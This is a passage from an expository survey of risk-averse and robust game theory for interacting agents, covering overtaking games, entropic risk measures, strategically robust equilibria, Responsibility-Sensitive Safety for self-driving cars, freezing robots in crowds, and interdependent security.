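For small games, Slumbers and colleagues use fictitious play, an old method in which players repeat a game and each plays the best reply to the average of the others' past play. They replace the usual best reply with the strategy that has the highest risk-averse score. They prove that if the players' strategies settle, they settle at an RAE. The strategies are guaranteed to settle only in certain classes of game, including two-player zero-sum games, but they usually settled in trials on random games as well.

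The proof requires the strategies themselves to settle, not just their averages over time. Two identical drivers who use ordinary fictitious play and begin with the same record always make the same choice. Over time each overtakes on 3/13 of trips, which matches the Nash equilibrium, but they overtake on the same trips. They therefore block the road 23 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, and each averages −7.7. With the variance penalty, the best reply changes gradually as the record changes, and in this game both drivers settle on the mixture in the table above and then randomise independently.

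A driving simulation has too many possible strategies to list. For such games, the researchers adapt an existing method called policy-space response oracles, which builds up a population of trained programs, starting with one that acts at random. A table records how well each program does against every other, and fictitious play uses it to find an RAE, treating each program as an action. The researchers then train a new program to do well against the RAE's mixture of programs, add it to the population and repeat the process. They did this seven times in the driving experiment.

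Each new program also has to learn to be risk-averse. The researchers penalise the variance of the reward from one step to the next, which is easier to compute than the variance of the total reward and puts an upper limit on it. They replace each step's reward g with g − λg² + 2λgy, where y is the average reward per step and λ is the weight of the penalty. In the driving experiment, λ was 0.5, and the reward was −2 for a crash and 2 for an arrival. If the average reward per step is 0.1, the formula roughly doubles the crash penalty, from −2 to −4.2, and removes most of the arrival bonus, which falls from 2 to 0.2. The new programs learn from these altered rewards whether or not another driver contributed to the outcome.

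### The driving experiment

The simulated road had two lanes, with two trained cars heading in opposite directions and six slow vehicles, three each way. Besides the rewards tied to crashing and arriving, a car earned 0.2 for each step at a good speed and lost 0.1 for coming very close to another vehicle. Slumbers and colleagues trained each method from five random starting points and tested it for 50 runs, with both cars drawn from the same population. In self-play, the simplest of the methods, a program trains only against its own latest version.

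| Training method | Average reward | Variance | Crashes | Arrivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAE | 4.36 | 0.33 | 5.5 | 46.0 |
| Self-play | 0.97 | 1.53 | 38.5 | 11.5 |
| Nash | 0.85 | 1.51 | 39.5 | 10.5 |
| Trembling-hand | 0.34 | 1.60 | 41.5 | 8.5 |
| Equal weight on all programs | −0.69 | 1.70 | 42.0 | 8.0 |
| Quantal response | 1.60 | 1.44 | 43.0 | 7.0 |

The RAE cars crashed a seventh as often as the best of the others. They waited behind the slow vehicle until the oncoming lane was clear and then overtook. The difference in crashes is many times larger than the variation between starting points, so luck in training can't explain it. (Crashes and arrivals add up to 50 for every method except RAE, where they add up to 51.5, so one of those two figures must be slightly off or follow a different count.)

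The experiment is less clear as evidence about risk aversion, because the RAE cars also had by far the highest average reward. The other methods aim only to maximise that average, so they did badly at their own task. One possible explanation is that mutual caution benefits everyone, as in the small overtaking game, where with γ = 0.5, the value in this experiment, it gives both drivers more than the Nash equilibrium does. But the other methods may also have trained poorly. One way to find out would be to put a single reward-maximising car among RAE cars and see whether it gains by pulling out early, but the researchers report no such test.

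They also say that their trembling-hand and quantal-response cars are probably only approximations, since the new programs in those populations learned from average reward in the ordinary way. The most useful missing comparison is with ordinary training that uses a larger crash penalty. The penalty for a crash was no larger than the reward for an arrival, and defenders of expected utility would want to correct that kind of payoff first. The training formula roughly doubled the crash penalty for RAE alone, which may explain part of the improvement.

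A second experiment, on a stag hunt, shows the same method giving up joint hunting for the safe option.

### Good surprises and rare disasters

Variance treats unexpectedly high payoffs the same as unexpectedly low ones. Suppose another agent offers to toss a fair coin and hand over 10 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Accepting has an average payoff of 5 and a variance of 25, so with γ = 1 it scores −20, while refusing scores 0. Whenever γ exceeds 0.2, the agent would rather refuse every time than accept every time, though accepting could never leave it worse off. If it can randomise, then with γ = 1 it accepts one offer in ten. Slumbers and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and name a penalty on only unexpectedly low payoffs as a goal for later work.

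Mazumdar and colleagues replace the variance with a convex risk measure, a kind of score that Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied introduced in mathematical finance. It assigns to an uncertain payoff X a number ρ(X), with higher numbers for more danger, and has three properties:

- If X is never better than Y, then ρ(X) is at least ρ(Y).
- Adding a certain amount m to the payoff lowers ρ by m.
- A blend of two payoffs is no more dangerous than the corresponding blend of their two scores.

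Variance minus average payoff satisfies the last two conditions and fails the first, as the coin toss shows. A common measure that satisfies all three is the entropic risk measure,

ρ(X) = (1/τ) · ln E[e^(−τX)]

where E is the average over what the other agent may do and τ sets the degree of caution. Its negative, −ρ, is the certain payoff that the agent regards as equally good. At τ = 0.1 the coin toss is worth 3.8, so the agent accepts it.

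For small risks, −ρ is close to the average minus τ/2 times the variance, so τ = 0.1 corresponds to γ = 0.05. The overtaking game with p = 0.01 shows how much the two differ when a loss is large.

| | Overtaking | Staying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average payoff | 19.3 | 4.95 |
| Average minus 0.05 times the variance | 16.9 | 4.94 |
| Entropic value −ρ, with τ = 0.1 | −4.81 | 4.94 |
| Probability of the other overtaking, as the agent treats it | 92% | 1.6% |

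The exponential gives a loss of 50 far more weight than squaring does. Variance therefore penalises gifts too much and rare disasters too little.

The last row comes from a theorem about convex risk measures. Using any such measure is equivalent to imagining an adversary who changes the other agent's probabilities to make the average payoff as low as possible, but incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the change. For the entropic measure, the penalty is 1/τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the agent overtakes, the adversary raises the probability of a double overtake from 1 to 92 percent. This lowers the average payoff to −44.2, and adding the penalty of 39.4 gives the −4.81 in the table. If the agent stays in lane, the adversary can do little harm and barely changes the probability. An agent that is averse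 to risk in this sense behaves as if it distrusts its own estimate of p, and its distrust grows with how much it could lose.

Defenders of expected utility can reply that their theory already covers much of this. The logarithm in the formula doesn't affect which action is best, so the entropic measure ranks pure actions exactly as expected utility does when the utility of a reward r is −e^(−τr). The cautious driver in the previous section, whose utility was −e^(−0.08r), was already using the entropic measure with τ = 0.08.

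The two approaches differ when the agent randomises. Mazumdar and colleagues distinguish two ways of applying a risk measure. In the action-dependent way, the agent scores the danger of each action separately and then averages the scores. For the entropic measure, this gives the same equilibria as expected utility with the exponential function. In the aggregate way, used in an RAE, the agent averages its payoffs over its own random choice before it scores the danger, so randomising works as a hedge. At τ = 0.1 and p = 0.01, a driver who applies the measure in the aggregate way overtakes on 44 percent of trips, while the expected-utility driver always stays in lane. The hedge may suit the owner of a large fleet whose cars all face the same behaviour on a given day, but it does not protect a passenger in a car that overtakes.

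### Agents that are cautious and make mistakes

Mazumdar and colleagues show that an equilibrium exists for both ways of applying a convex risk measure, again because both leave out the agent's own randomness. Finding an equilibrium is still hard in general, because risk aversion alone doesn't make it easier and can even make it harder. Two-player zero-sum games are among the few that are easy to solve, but they stop being zero-sum when both players are risk-averse, since some changes are then bad for both.

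The researchers therefore assume that each agent dislikes the risk that others cause and also chooses imperfectly, in the way that McKelvey and Palfrey described. The result is a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE). With entropic risk and the logit formula, the driver chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(−λρ). Suppose λ = 0.1, τ = 0.1 and the other driver pulls out once in a hundred trips. The risk-averse driver then overtakes on 27 percent of trips, compared with 81 percent for a driver with the same λ who cares only about the average. When two risk-averse drivers meet and behave alike, each overtakes 6.3 percent of the time, and they block the road in about one meeting in 250. Without the aversion to risk, they would block it in one meeting in nine.

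The combination makes the equilibrium much easier to find. The proof gives each player's imaginary adversary a place in the game, so that two players become four. The four then learn by a no-regret method, meaning one whose average result ends up no worse than that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. In most games the long-run outcome of such learning can involve players whose choices depend on one another, as if they were watching the same traffic light. Under a certain condition, however, each player's average strategy forms an RQE, with no need for coordination. With logit mistakes, and a measure that charges the adversary a little differently from the entropic one, the condition for two players is

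λ₁λ₂ ≤ τ₁τ₂

The condition doesn't depend on the payoffs, so a designer can check it without knowing the game. Two agents that are alike satisfy it if their caution τ is at least as great as their precision λ. But agents that almost never make mistakes have a large λ, so they also need a large τ, which lets the adversary change the probabilities with almost no penalty. Nearly perfect choice is therefore easy to compute only for agents that plan for nearly the worst case. With more than two players the condition is stricter, because each player's tendency to err has to offset terms from all the others.

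Mazumdar and colleagues argue that people fall within the range where computation is easy. They took 13 two-player games, all variants of the coin game above, from two earlier laboratory studies. In one, a player chooses between a safe option that pays 200 or 160 and a risky one that pays 370 or 10. For every game, they found values of λ and τ that satisfy the condition and reproduce people's average play to within 1 percent.

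That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average play in such a game consists of only two numbers, one for each player, and the researchers set the model's four adjustable parameters separately for each game. A stricter test would set the parameters using some games and then predict play in the others. Repeated runs of their algorithm also differed by about 2 percent, which is more than the error they report for the fit.

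Another test of the method used a six-by-six grid with a cliff, where two agents walk to separate goals. Each step goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9, but only 0.5 when the agents are close together, which makes a fall more likely. With one choice of parameters, the second agent kept out of the first one's way and never reached its goal. With another, both reached their goals by a riskier shared route, and the first agent waited in a corner for the second to pass. The outcome therefore depends on the parameters, and too much caution can keep an agent safe but prevent it from completing its task.

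Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, extended the theory for two players. They show that if the terms for caution and mistakes are strong enough, a game has only one RQE, and that a small change in the payoffs changes the strategies only a little. An ordinary reward-maximising driver's strategy can change sharply after a small change in the payoffs, as it does at a collision penalty of 1,485.

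When there is only one equilibrium, drivers cannot cause a jam by expecting different equilibria. But if the two drivers in the overtaking game are identical, they must behave alike in that single equilibrium. This excludes the arrangement in which one overtakes and the other yields, although the drivers would do best by taking turns in those roles.

Zhang and Mazumdar also consider games that go on indefinitely, and prove that a form of Q-learning, a standard method by which programs learn the value of actions, finds the RQE. Their guarantee requires agents that care little about the future. The discount factor, which is the weight of a reward one step ahead relative to an immediate one, may be at most

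α / (α + 2L(√A₁ + √A₂))

A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of actions available to the two players. α measures the strength of the terms for caution and mistakes, and L bounds how fast the adversary's penalty can grow. If each player has two actions and α and L both equal 1, the limit on the discount factor is 0.15. Designers of driving programs usually set the discount factor close to 1, because a crash may come many steps after the decision that caused it. The proof doesn't show that learning fails above the limit, and Zhang and Mazumdar suggest trying higher values, but they ran no experiments.

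*Beyond Nominal Equilibria* (Jeloka, Ganguly and Tsiotras, 2026) applies the same concern to very large groups, such as the trading programs and the human investors in a stock market. It represents each group by one typical member and by how the group is spread over its possible states. A trading program can't observe how all the human investors will behave, and panic or herding may make them depart from the forecast. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists in which each group is averse to that risk, and that a version of fictitious play approaches it. Its agents prepare for the worst course that the other groups could actually take within a fixed distance of the forecast, rather than for an adversary who is penalised for changing it.

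## The view that agents should guard against the worst plausible behaviour

The risk measures in the previous section depend on an estimate of p, the probability that the other driver pulls out. Some designers would rather not rely on a single number. They specify a range of plausible behaviour for the other agent, work out the worst outcome each action could have within that range, and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

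Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms in 1989, and it explains the bets on Ellsberg's urns. Suppose someone thinks that between 40 and 60 percent of the balls in the unknown urn are red. At worst, a bet on red wins 40 percent of the time, and so does a bet on green. Both are worse than an even bet on the known urn, so the rule favours the known urn for either colour, a preference that no single estimate of the share of red balls could justify.

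### The best guaranteed payoff

The widest range contains everything the other agent can do. The strategy with the best guaranteed payoff over that range is called a security strategy. In the overtaking game, a driver who stays in lane gets 0 at worst, and one who overtakes gets −50 at worst. Overtaking on a random share x of trips has a worst-case average of −50x, so any overtaking lowers the guarantee, and the security strategy is to stay. A driver can work this out from their own payoffs alone, without knowing what the other driver wants, believes or is likely to do.

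A security strategy can also be random. The fugitive's mixture of the three bridges is one, because it gives about a 60 percent chance of survival even if the pursuer learns the exact probabilities. In a two-player zero-sum game like this one, the security strategies are also the Nash equilibrium strategies, so an agent that guards against the worst gives up no expected payoff at equilibrium.

The overtaking game is not zero-sum, since a jam hurts both drivers, and guarding against the worst case greatly lowers a driver's average payoff. If the other driver pulls out once in a hundred trips, a driver who stays averages 4.95, while one who pulls out averages 19.3. Staying guarantees a payoff of at least 0, which is not very attractive.

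### A range around what the agent expects

Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, proposed a compromise. Each agent expects the others to play certain strategies but prepares for the worst strategies within a distance ε of them. A set of strategies is a strategically robust equilibrium if each agent's strategy p is the one that maximises

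min U(p, σ), over all σ within distance ε of the others' equilibrium strategies

Here U is the agent's average payoff and σ is what the others might do. When ε is zero, σ can only be the expected behaviour, and the definition becomes that of a Nash equilibrium. When ε has no limit, σ can be any behaviour, and each agent plays a security strategy.

If the other agent has only two actions, the distance between two of its strategies is the difference in the probability they give to either action. A driver who expects the other to overtake with probability 0.01 therefore prepares for any probability up to 0.01 + ε. A higher probability is worse for the driver whatever the driver does, so only the highest one matters. Staying has the better average outcome once that probability exceeds 3/13 (about 0.231), which requires ε to be larger than about 0.22.

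When both drivers reason in this way and behave alike, each overtakes with probability 3/13 − ε until that reaches zero.

| ε | Each driver overtakes | Both overtake | Each driver's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (Nash) | 23.1% | 1 meeting in 19 | 3.85 |
| 0.10 | 13.1% | 1 meeting in 58 | 5.20 |
| 0.15 | 8.1% | 1 meeting in 153 | 5.38 |
| 0.20 | 3.1% | 1 meeting in about 1,060 | 5.25 |
| 0.24 or more | never | never | 5.00 |

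The arrangement in which one driver always overtakes and the other always yields persisted under every correction to the collision payoff, but it disappears once ε exceeds 0.231, because the overtaker can no longer be certain of a clear road. If the two remedies are combined by also raising the penalty for a double overtake from 50 to 500, an ε of 0.03 is enough to keep both drivers in lane.

Here ε is a probability, so unlike the variance penalty γ, it doesn't depend on the units of the payoffs. An agent following the rule also wouldn't turn down the free coin toss, since even the worst coin in the range leaves the agent no poorer.

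The two parameters also respond differently to rare dangers. When the other driver's rate of dangerous trips falls from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, the γ needed to keep a driver in lane rises tenfold, while the ε needed rises only from 0.221 to 0.230, because ε is so much larger than the estimated rate. A driver with ε at 0.25 stays in lane whether the recorded rate is one dangerous trip in ten or one in a million. Using that value requires justifying the assumption that a driver with a spotless record might pull out a quarter of the time.

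With more than two actions, the agent also needs a measure of how different the actions are. Lanzetti and colleagues measure a shift in probability from one action to another as the amount shifted times the distance between the actions. Suppose the other driver can stay, edge out or overtake, with one unit of distance between neighbouring actions. With ε at 0.2, the worst case can include a shift of 20 percent of the probability from staying to edging out, or of 10 percent from staying to overtaking. By choosing the distances, the designer can represent some errors as more likely than others.

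This measure can also include actions to which the agent assigns zero probability. In the entropic measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence prevents the imagined adversary from adding such actions, so if the estimate of p is exactly zero, the driver overtakes however cautious it is. With several other agents, the range also includes coordinated departures from expected behaviour, such as two cars that pull out together because the same glare blinded both cameras.

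In one example, a car approaches a father and daughter who want to cross the road. The car can keep its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. If the car keeps its speed and the family crosses, the payoffs are −50 and −100. In one Nash equilibrium, the car keeps its speed and the family waits. In another, the car stops and the family crosses, and a third involves random choices. If both sides play security strategies, the car stops and the family waits, so neither proceeds.

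At an ε of 0.03, an equilibrium in which the car slows down and the family waits replaces the one in which the car keeps its speed. It is the only equilibrium from 0.11 to about 0.65, above which the gridlock replaces it. The car also does better on average by slowing down than by keeping its speed once about 3 percent of families step out. The researchers believe most human drivers would slow down too, which is plausible, but they offer no observations of drivers.

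As in the table above, caution can raise everybody's average, an effect called coordination via robustification. It also occurs in an inspection game. A worker gets 5 for working, 10 for shirking undetected and 0 for being caught. The employer gets 5 if the worker works without an inspection, 0 if the inspection was needless, −5 for catching a shirker and −10 for missing one. At the Nash equilibrium, the worker shirks half the time and the employer inspects half the time, for averages of 5 and −2.5. With ε at 0.1, both rates fall to 40 percent and the averages rise to 5.4 and −1.4. However, no theorem guarantees such a gain in general, and in a stag hunt the same caution can leave both hunters without the stag.

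The equilibrium exists whenever the usual conditions for a Nash equilibrium hold. Finding one is in general no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, which is itself hard.

### When errors build up over time

A small departure from expected behaviour can do more damage when agents act repeatedly on the same system than when they meet once, because its effects can grow. *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026) gives an example in which two agents try to keep a quantity x near zero. Left alone, x grows by 5 percent per step, and each agent incurs a penalty based on the square of its own corrections. At the Nash equilibrium, x shrinks by only about 2 percent per step for most of the period, so it may grow instead if one agent corrects slightly less than the other expects.

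To guard against this, each agent plans against an imagined adversary who controls the other agent. The adversary tries to raise the planning agent's cost but incurs a penalty of m times the square of its departure from the other agent's expected action. A larger m, like a smaller ε, keeps the adversary closer to the expected behaviour. When the first agent plans with m = 1.2, x shrinks by more than half at each step, so a moderate lapse by the second agent does little harm.

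A version with one step shows why. Let x start at 1, let each agent make one push, u₁ and u₂, and let each pay the square of its own push plus the square of the remaining error, z = 1 + u₁ + u₂. If the adversary may replace u₂ at a penalty of m, its best choice multiplies the first agent's cost for the error by

m / (m − 1)

At m = 2, the agent acts as if the cost of the error were doubled. As m falls towards 1, this multiplier grows without limit, and below 1 the adversary can make the cost infinite, so no plan is better than any other. In this simple case, guarding against the other agent amounts to correcting a payoff, except that the size of the correction follows from an assumption about that agent.

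The example also shows why caution can help both agents. Two ordinary agents each push by a third, which leaves an error of a third and gives each a cost of 0.222. Both push too little because each agent's push adds only to its own cost, while the smaller error benefits both. With m at 2, each pushes by 0.4 and has a cost of 0.20, the lowest they can reach with equal costs. As m approaches 1, each pushes by nearly a half and the cost rises to about 0.25, which is higher than without caution.

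In a three-step simulation, Velasevic and colleagues added a random bias to the second agent's behaviour. They drew 100,000 biases and compared a robust first agent with one that followed the Nash equilibrium. In the worst 5 percent of cases, the cost was at least 10.80 for the Nash agent and at least 8.12 for the robust agent, a reduction of 25 percent. Robustness also lowered the median cost from 1.35 to 1.26, but in the easiest cases it raised the 5th percentile from 0.04 to 0.32.

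*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (2026), by the same three researchers, connects the method to robust control, the branch of engineering that treats everything outside a controller as a hostile disturbance. A second penalty, on the size of the adversary's action, keeps the problem solvable when m falls to zero and the agent no longer takes account of what the others are expected to do. The paper proves that, in games without a fixed end, sufficiently cautious agents can find an equilibrium by repeatedly choosing best replies. This equilibrium is the only one within a region that grows with their caution.

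One of its tests has five agents in a star-shaped network, with one at the centre. When the others behaved as expected, planning for the worst raised the central agent's cost from 2.45 to 4.51. When two of them turned hostile, it lowered the cost from 19.70 to 9.18. Planning for the worst therefore lowers the average cost if the chance of such hostility is above about 16 percent. That threshold may be too low, since the hostile agents used exactly the strategy that the central agent had prepared for.

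Mutual caution can also benefit the agents while harming others. In a simulated market, four firms held back output to guard against the possibility that rivals would flood the market. Each firm's return rose from 46.3 to 53.0 as caution increased, then fell to 48.5 with further caution. The researchers call the general effect a free lunch, but the game doesn't include customers, who are harmed by restricted supply. The result looks much like the petrol stations' high margins.

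A third test, on a line of four vehicles, is closer to everyday driving. When the vehicles started too close together, robust followers settled at a gap larger than the desired 20, while nearly ordinary followers approached 20 from below. When the vehicles started 20 apart, caution made no difference. Even in this test, the strength of the caution is a number, m, that nobody can observe on a road.

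### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, replace such a parameter with physical limits on what other drivers will do. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted an alternative to proving safety by mileage. People cause about one death per million hours of driving, and the researchers thought society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by test drives would take some 30 billion miles, and testers would have to start again after any change to the software.

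RSS also does not promise that a car will never be in an accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others in front, behind and on both sides, can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. It could avoid that position only by staying parked. RSS instead adopts the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The car must allow for the worst that others may reasonably do, and it must never cause an accident itself.

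The simplest rule concerns a car following another in the same lane. The follower must be able to stop in time if the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The smallest safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / (2 b) − v_f² / (2 B)

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols are:

- v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate before it responds.
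- b is the least it will brake once it does respond.
- B is the most that the front car is assumed to brake.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres.

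Only B concerns the other driver, and changing B alone has a large effect. The last column below shows how many cars can pass per hour if each is five metres long and keeps exactly this distance.

| Hardest braking assumed of the front car (m/s²) | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 46.5 m | about 2,100 |
| 6 | 84 m | about 1,200 |
| 8 | 102.75 m | about 1,000 |
| No limit | 159 m | about 660 |

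With no limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, the follower must assume the worst case, that it could stop instantly. Assuming gentle braking lets three times as many cars through, but safety is then guaranteed only if the car ahead brakes no harder than assumed. If the follower keeps a gap of 46.5 metres and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the follower could hit it at a relative speed of about 21 metres per second, or 75 km/h. The follower can rely less on the assumption if it responds faster and brakes harder. A car that responds in half a second and always brakes at 8 m/s² needs only 19 metres, even behind a driver who may brake just as hard.

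When the gap falls below the safe distance, the follower must brake at b or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this will never hit the one in front, provided that the front car neither brakes harder than B nor reverses. The car can apply the rule to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest result, so the calculation stays manageable in heavy traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used a theorem-proving program to prove that the rule prevents collisions along the lane, within its model of how cars move.

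For two cars heading towards each other, as when one is overtaking, the rule requires enough room for both to respond and stop. With the same figures, and braking of at least 4 m/s² from each car, that is 318 metres. The rule assumes that the other driver will also brake, which a driver guarding against every possible behaviour could not assume.

The rear car can't inspect the brakes of every car it follows, so B is a judgement about what drivers may expect of one another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that the model's line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the limits, with different values for wet or icy roads. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published standard 2846, which lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that such safety models should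 take into account but does not set their numerical values.

### The freezing robot

A car following another can always slow down and leave more room, but a robot crossing a station hall has people on every side. Suppose pedestrians stand three metres apart and each may walk in any direction at 1.4 metres per second. After just over a second, the areas that two neighbours could have reached begin to overlap. A robot that moves at one metre per second and starts a few metres away can't pass between them without entering space that one of them might occupy. If the robot must be safe whatever the pedestrians do, it has no path through the crowd.

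Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the freezing robot problem in 2010. Trautman (2013) defines it in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*: in a sufficiently complex environment, a planning program judges every way forward to be unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive movements, although a usable path typically exists. This is the most damaging objection to guarding against the worst plausible behaviour, because a robot that never reaches its destination is useless.

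Predicting people's movements better can narrow the range of behaviour a robot must guard against, which helps when the predictions are too wide. But *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) restates an argument that even perfect predictions of each person's path would not be enough. In a dense crowd, those paths may leave no gap, because people make room only when somebody approaches. A robot that treats their movements as fixed will not account for the gap that its own approach would create. This problem affects robots that maximise their average payoff against a fixed forecast as well as those that guard against the worst case.

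The proposed solution is to predict the robot's path and the people's paths together, assuming that everyone helps to avoid collisions. Trautman, Ma and colleagues built such a model in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* and tested it in 488 runs through dense crowds. They concluded that a model of cooperation is critical for moving through crowds safely and efficiently. The designers of RSS also allow for cooperation. They reject a rule under which a car changes lanes only if no other driver has to adjust, because such a car would block traffic.

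However, a robot that expects people to make room may rely on this too much, like the driver who always overtakes because the other one yields. Some researchers therefore test robots among simulated people who don't make room for them. In the simulator used for *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), 20 simulated people in a space 12 metres square avoid one another but ignore the robot, so it can't get through by making them move aside.

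In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) measured how much room real people make. Pairs of participants built towers of blocks in a space 3.5 metres square while a robot drove between the same tables at up to 0.3 metres per second. The analysis covered 80 people, half at the University of Michigan and half at a laboratory in Toulouse. The researchers used the movements to calculate how much each side did to avoid an approaching collision. A positive score means that someone moved out of the way, and a negative score means that they moved towards a more direct collision.

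| Site and robot | Robot's effort to avoid people | People's effort to avoid the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan, 25 kg robot | 0.032 | −0.041 |
| Toulouse, 227 kg robot | 0.183 | 0.024 |

At both sites the robot contributed more than the people, and in Michigan the people's average contribution was negative. They often ignored the Michigan robot, which was smaller, and reached around it for their blocks, and it sometimes got stuck beside a table. Its size may explain why they gave it less room, but the sites differed in other ways, including the participants' ages.

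Each pair worked with five versions of the robot. Two used predictors that allow for cooperation, one through explicit rules and one learned from recordings of pedestrians. Neither made the team clearly more productive than the simpler predictors did. Both did worse than a version that ignored people, perhaps because it drove straight to its goals and people moved out of its way. One participant found the version that ignored people more predictable, although people reported less discomfort with the learned predictor. A robot that ignores people is mostly a nuisance at such a low speed, but the same method would be intolerable at the speed of a car.

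*HiCrowd* (2026) reports a more encouraging trial in a crowded science museum during a holiday. The robot made 20 crossings without colliding or freezing, though it often had to get around about ten people. With so few crossings, a failure rate as high as one in seven could still have gone unnoticed. For safety, a supervisor walked with the robot and held its handle throughout, so visitors may have been making way for the supervisor.

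The two studies suggest that how much room people make for a robot depends on the place, the task and perhaps the robot itself. A designer could prepare the robot for people who don't yield while still assuming that they won't move into its path, though even that assumption would often have been wrong in the Michigan workshop.

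## The view that shared rules must limit the danger at its source

A driver who always leaves enough room to stop is protected from the car in front, but that car is just as dangerous to everyone else, and the careful driver may still endanger others. Economists use the term externality for a cost or benefit of an agent's action that falls on others instead of the agent. Supporters of shared rules argue that agents will keep causing such costs until somebody charges for them, forbids them or makes the agent liable for them.

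The overtaking game can illustrate pricing. A driver who pulls out lowers the other driver's payoff from 5 to 0 if that driver stays in lane, and from 20 to −50 if that driver also pulls out. Suppose a road authority charges overtakers for these losses, 5 in the first case and 70 in the second. Overtaking is then worth 15 against a driver who stays and −120 against one who overtakes. When both drivers behave alike, each now overtakes with probability 1/13 instead of 3/13, and they block the road in one meeting in 169 instead of one in 19. Not counting the charges, each driver averages 5.38, up from 3.85. No other shared rate of overtaking would give a higher average if the drivers choose independently.

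A ban on overtaking would give each driver 5, slightly less than the charge does, but a rule that made them take turns would give each 10. The charge makes drivers take into account the harm they do, but it doesn't determine which of the two should go first.

### Interdependent security

Sometimes one agent's carelessness also gives others less reason to be careful. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this with two airlines that must each decide whether to screen the bags they check in. A bomb may be in one of an airline's own bags or in a bag transferred from the other airline, and there is no time to screen transferred bags.

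Let c be the cost of screening and L the loss if a plane blows up. If an airline doesn't screen its own bags, one of them destroys its plane with probability p. If the other airline doesn't screen, a bag transferred from that airline destroys the first airline's plane with probability q. A second bomb on the same plane adds nothing to the loss.

If the other airline screens, an airline that screens too removes all of its risk, worth pL, so screening pays if c is below pL. If the other airline does not screen, an airline that screens still expects to lose qL. One that doesn't screen expects to lose pL + (1 − p)qL. Screening therefore saves the difference between these two amounts, and it pays only if

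c < p(1 − q)L

The factor 1 − q appears because, with probability q, a transferred bag would have destroyed the plane anyway.

The same reasoning applies to other agents that can pass losses on. Suppose L = 1000, p = 0.1, q = 0.2 and c = 90. The expected costs are listed below, with the first agent's first.

| | Second agent protects | Second agent does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent protects | 90, 90 | 290, 100 |
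| First agent does not | 100, 290 | 280, 280 |

Protection is worth 100 to an agent if its neighbour is protected and 80 if not. If protection costs 90, there are two equilibria, one in which both agents protect themselves and one in which neither does. Each agent is 190 worse off in the second. As in the stag hunt, each agent needs some trust in the other, because it should protect itself only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

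The remedies in the earlier sections don't help here. Two agents with correct payoffs and correct beliefs about each other can remain unprotected indefinitely. An agent that guards against the worst case also stays unprotected, because its worst case is an unprotected neighbour, and protecting itself then costs 290 while doing nothing costs 280.

More neighbours can make the problem worse. In a block of flats, a fire may spread from any unprotected flat. If m neighbours are unprotected and each can pass on a fire with probability q, a sprinkler is worth p(1 − q)^m L. With the same figures, the sprinkler is worth 80 with one unprotected neighbour, 33 with five and 11 with ten. Kunreuther and Heal note that a fire usually damages only a few floors, but a computer virus can reach every machine on a network. As an unprotected network grows, the value of protecting one machine falls towards zero.

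However, a regulator may not have to persuade everyone. In *Modeling interdependent risks*, Heal and Kunreuther (2007) studied the smallest group whose protection would lead all the others to protect themselves. Suppose fire can spread between any two of eleven flats, and a sprinkler costs 60. Once eight flats have sprinklers, each of the other three has only two unprotected neighbours. A sprinkler is then worth 64 to each of the three remaining owners, so they will all install one. If only seven flats have sprinklers, a sprinkler is worth 51 to each of the four remaining owners, and none of them will install one.

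This works only because protection becomes more valuable as others adopt it. A vaccine becomes less valuable as others get vaccinated, because it also protects against infection from other people. *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* (2015) proves that when protection also stops losses passed on by others, an agent's incentive to invest falls as others invest more. In that case, persuading a few agents to invest first gives the rest less reason to do so.

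### Fines, liability, insurance and rules

In the two-agent example, a fine of just over 10 for being unprotected is enough to make protection the better choice whatever the neighbour does. Both agents then protect themselves, so neither pays the fine. A subsidy of the same size would have the same effect, but someone would have to pay it.

The fine has to be larger if protection costs more than pL. At a cost of 150, neither agent would protect itself even if the other did, although each would bear 150 instead of 280 if both did. The fine would have to exceed 70 to make protection the better choice whatever the other agent does. A simple requirement to protect would also need enforcement, because each agent could save 50 by breaking it while the other complied. At a cost of 90, neither agent gains by stopping once both comply.

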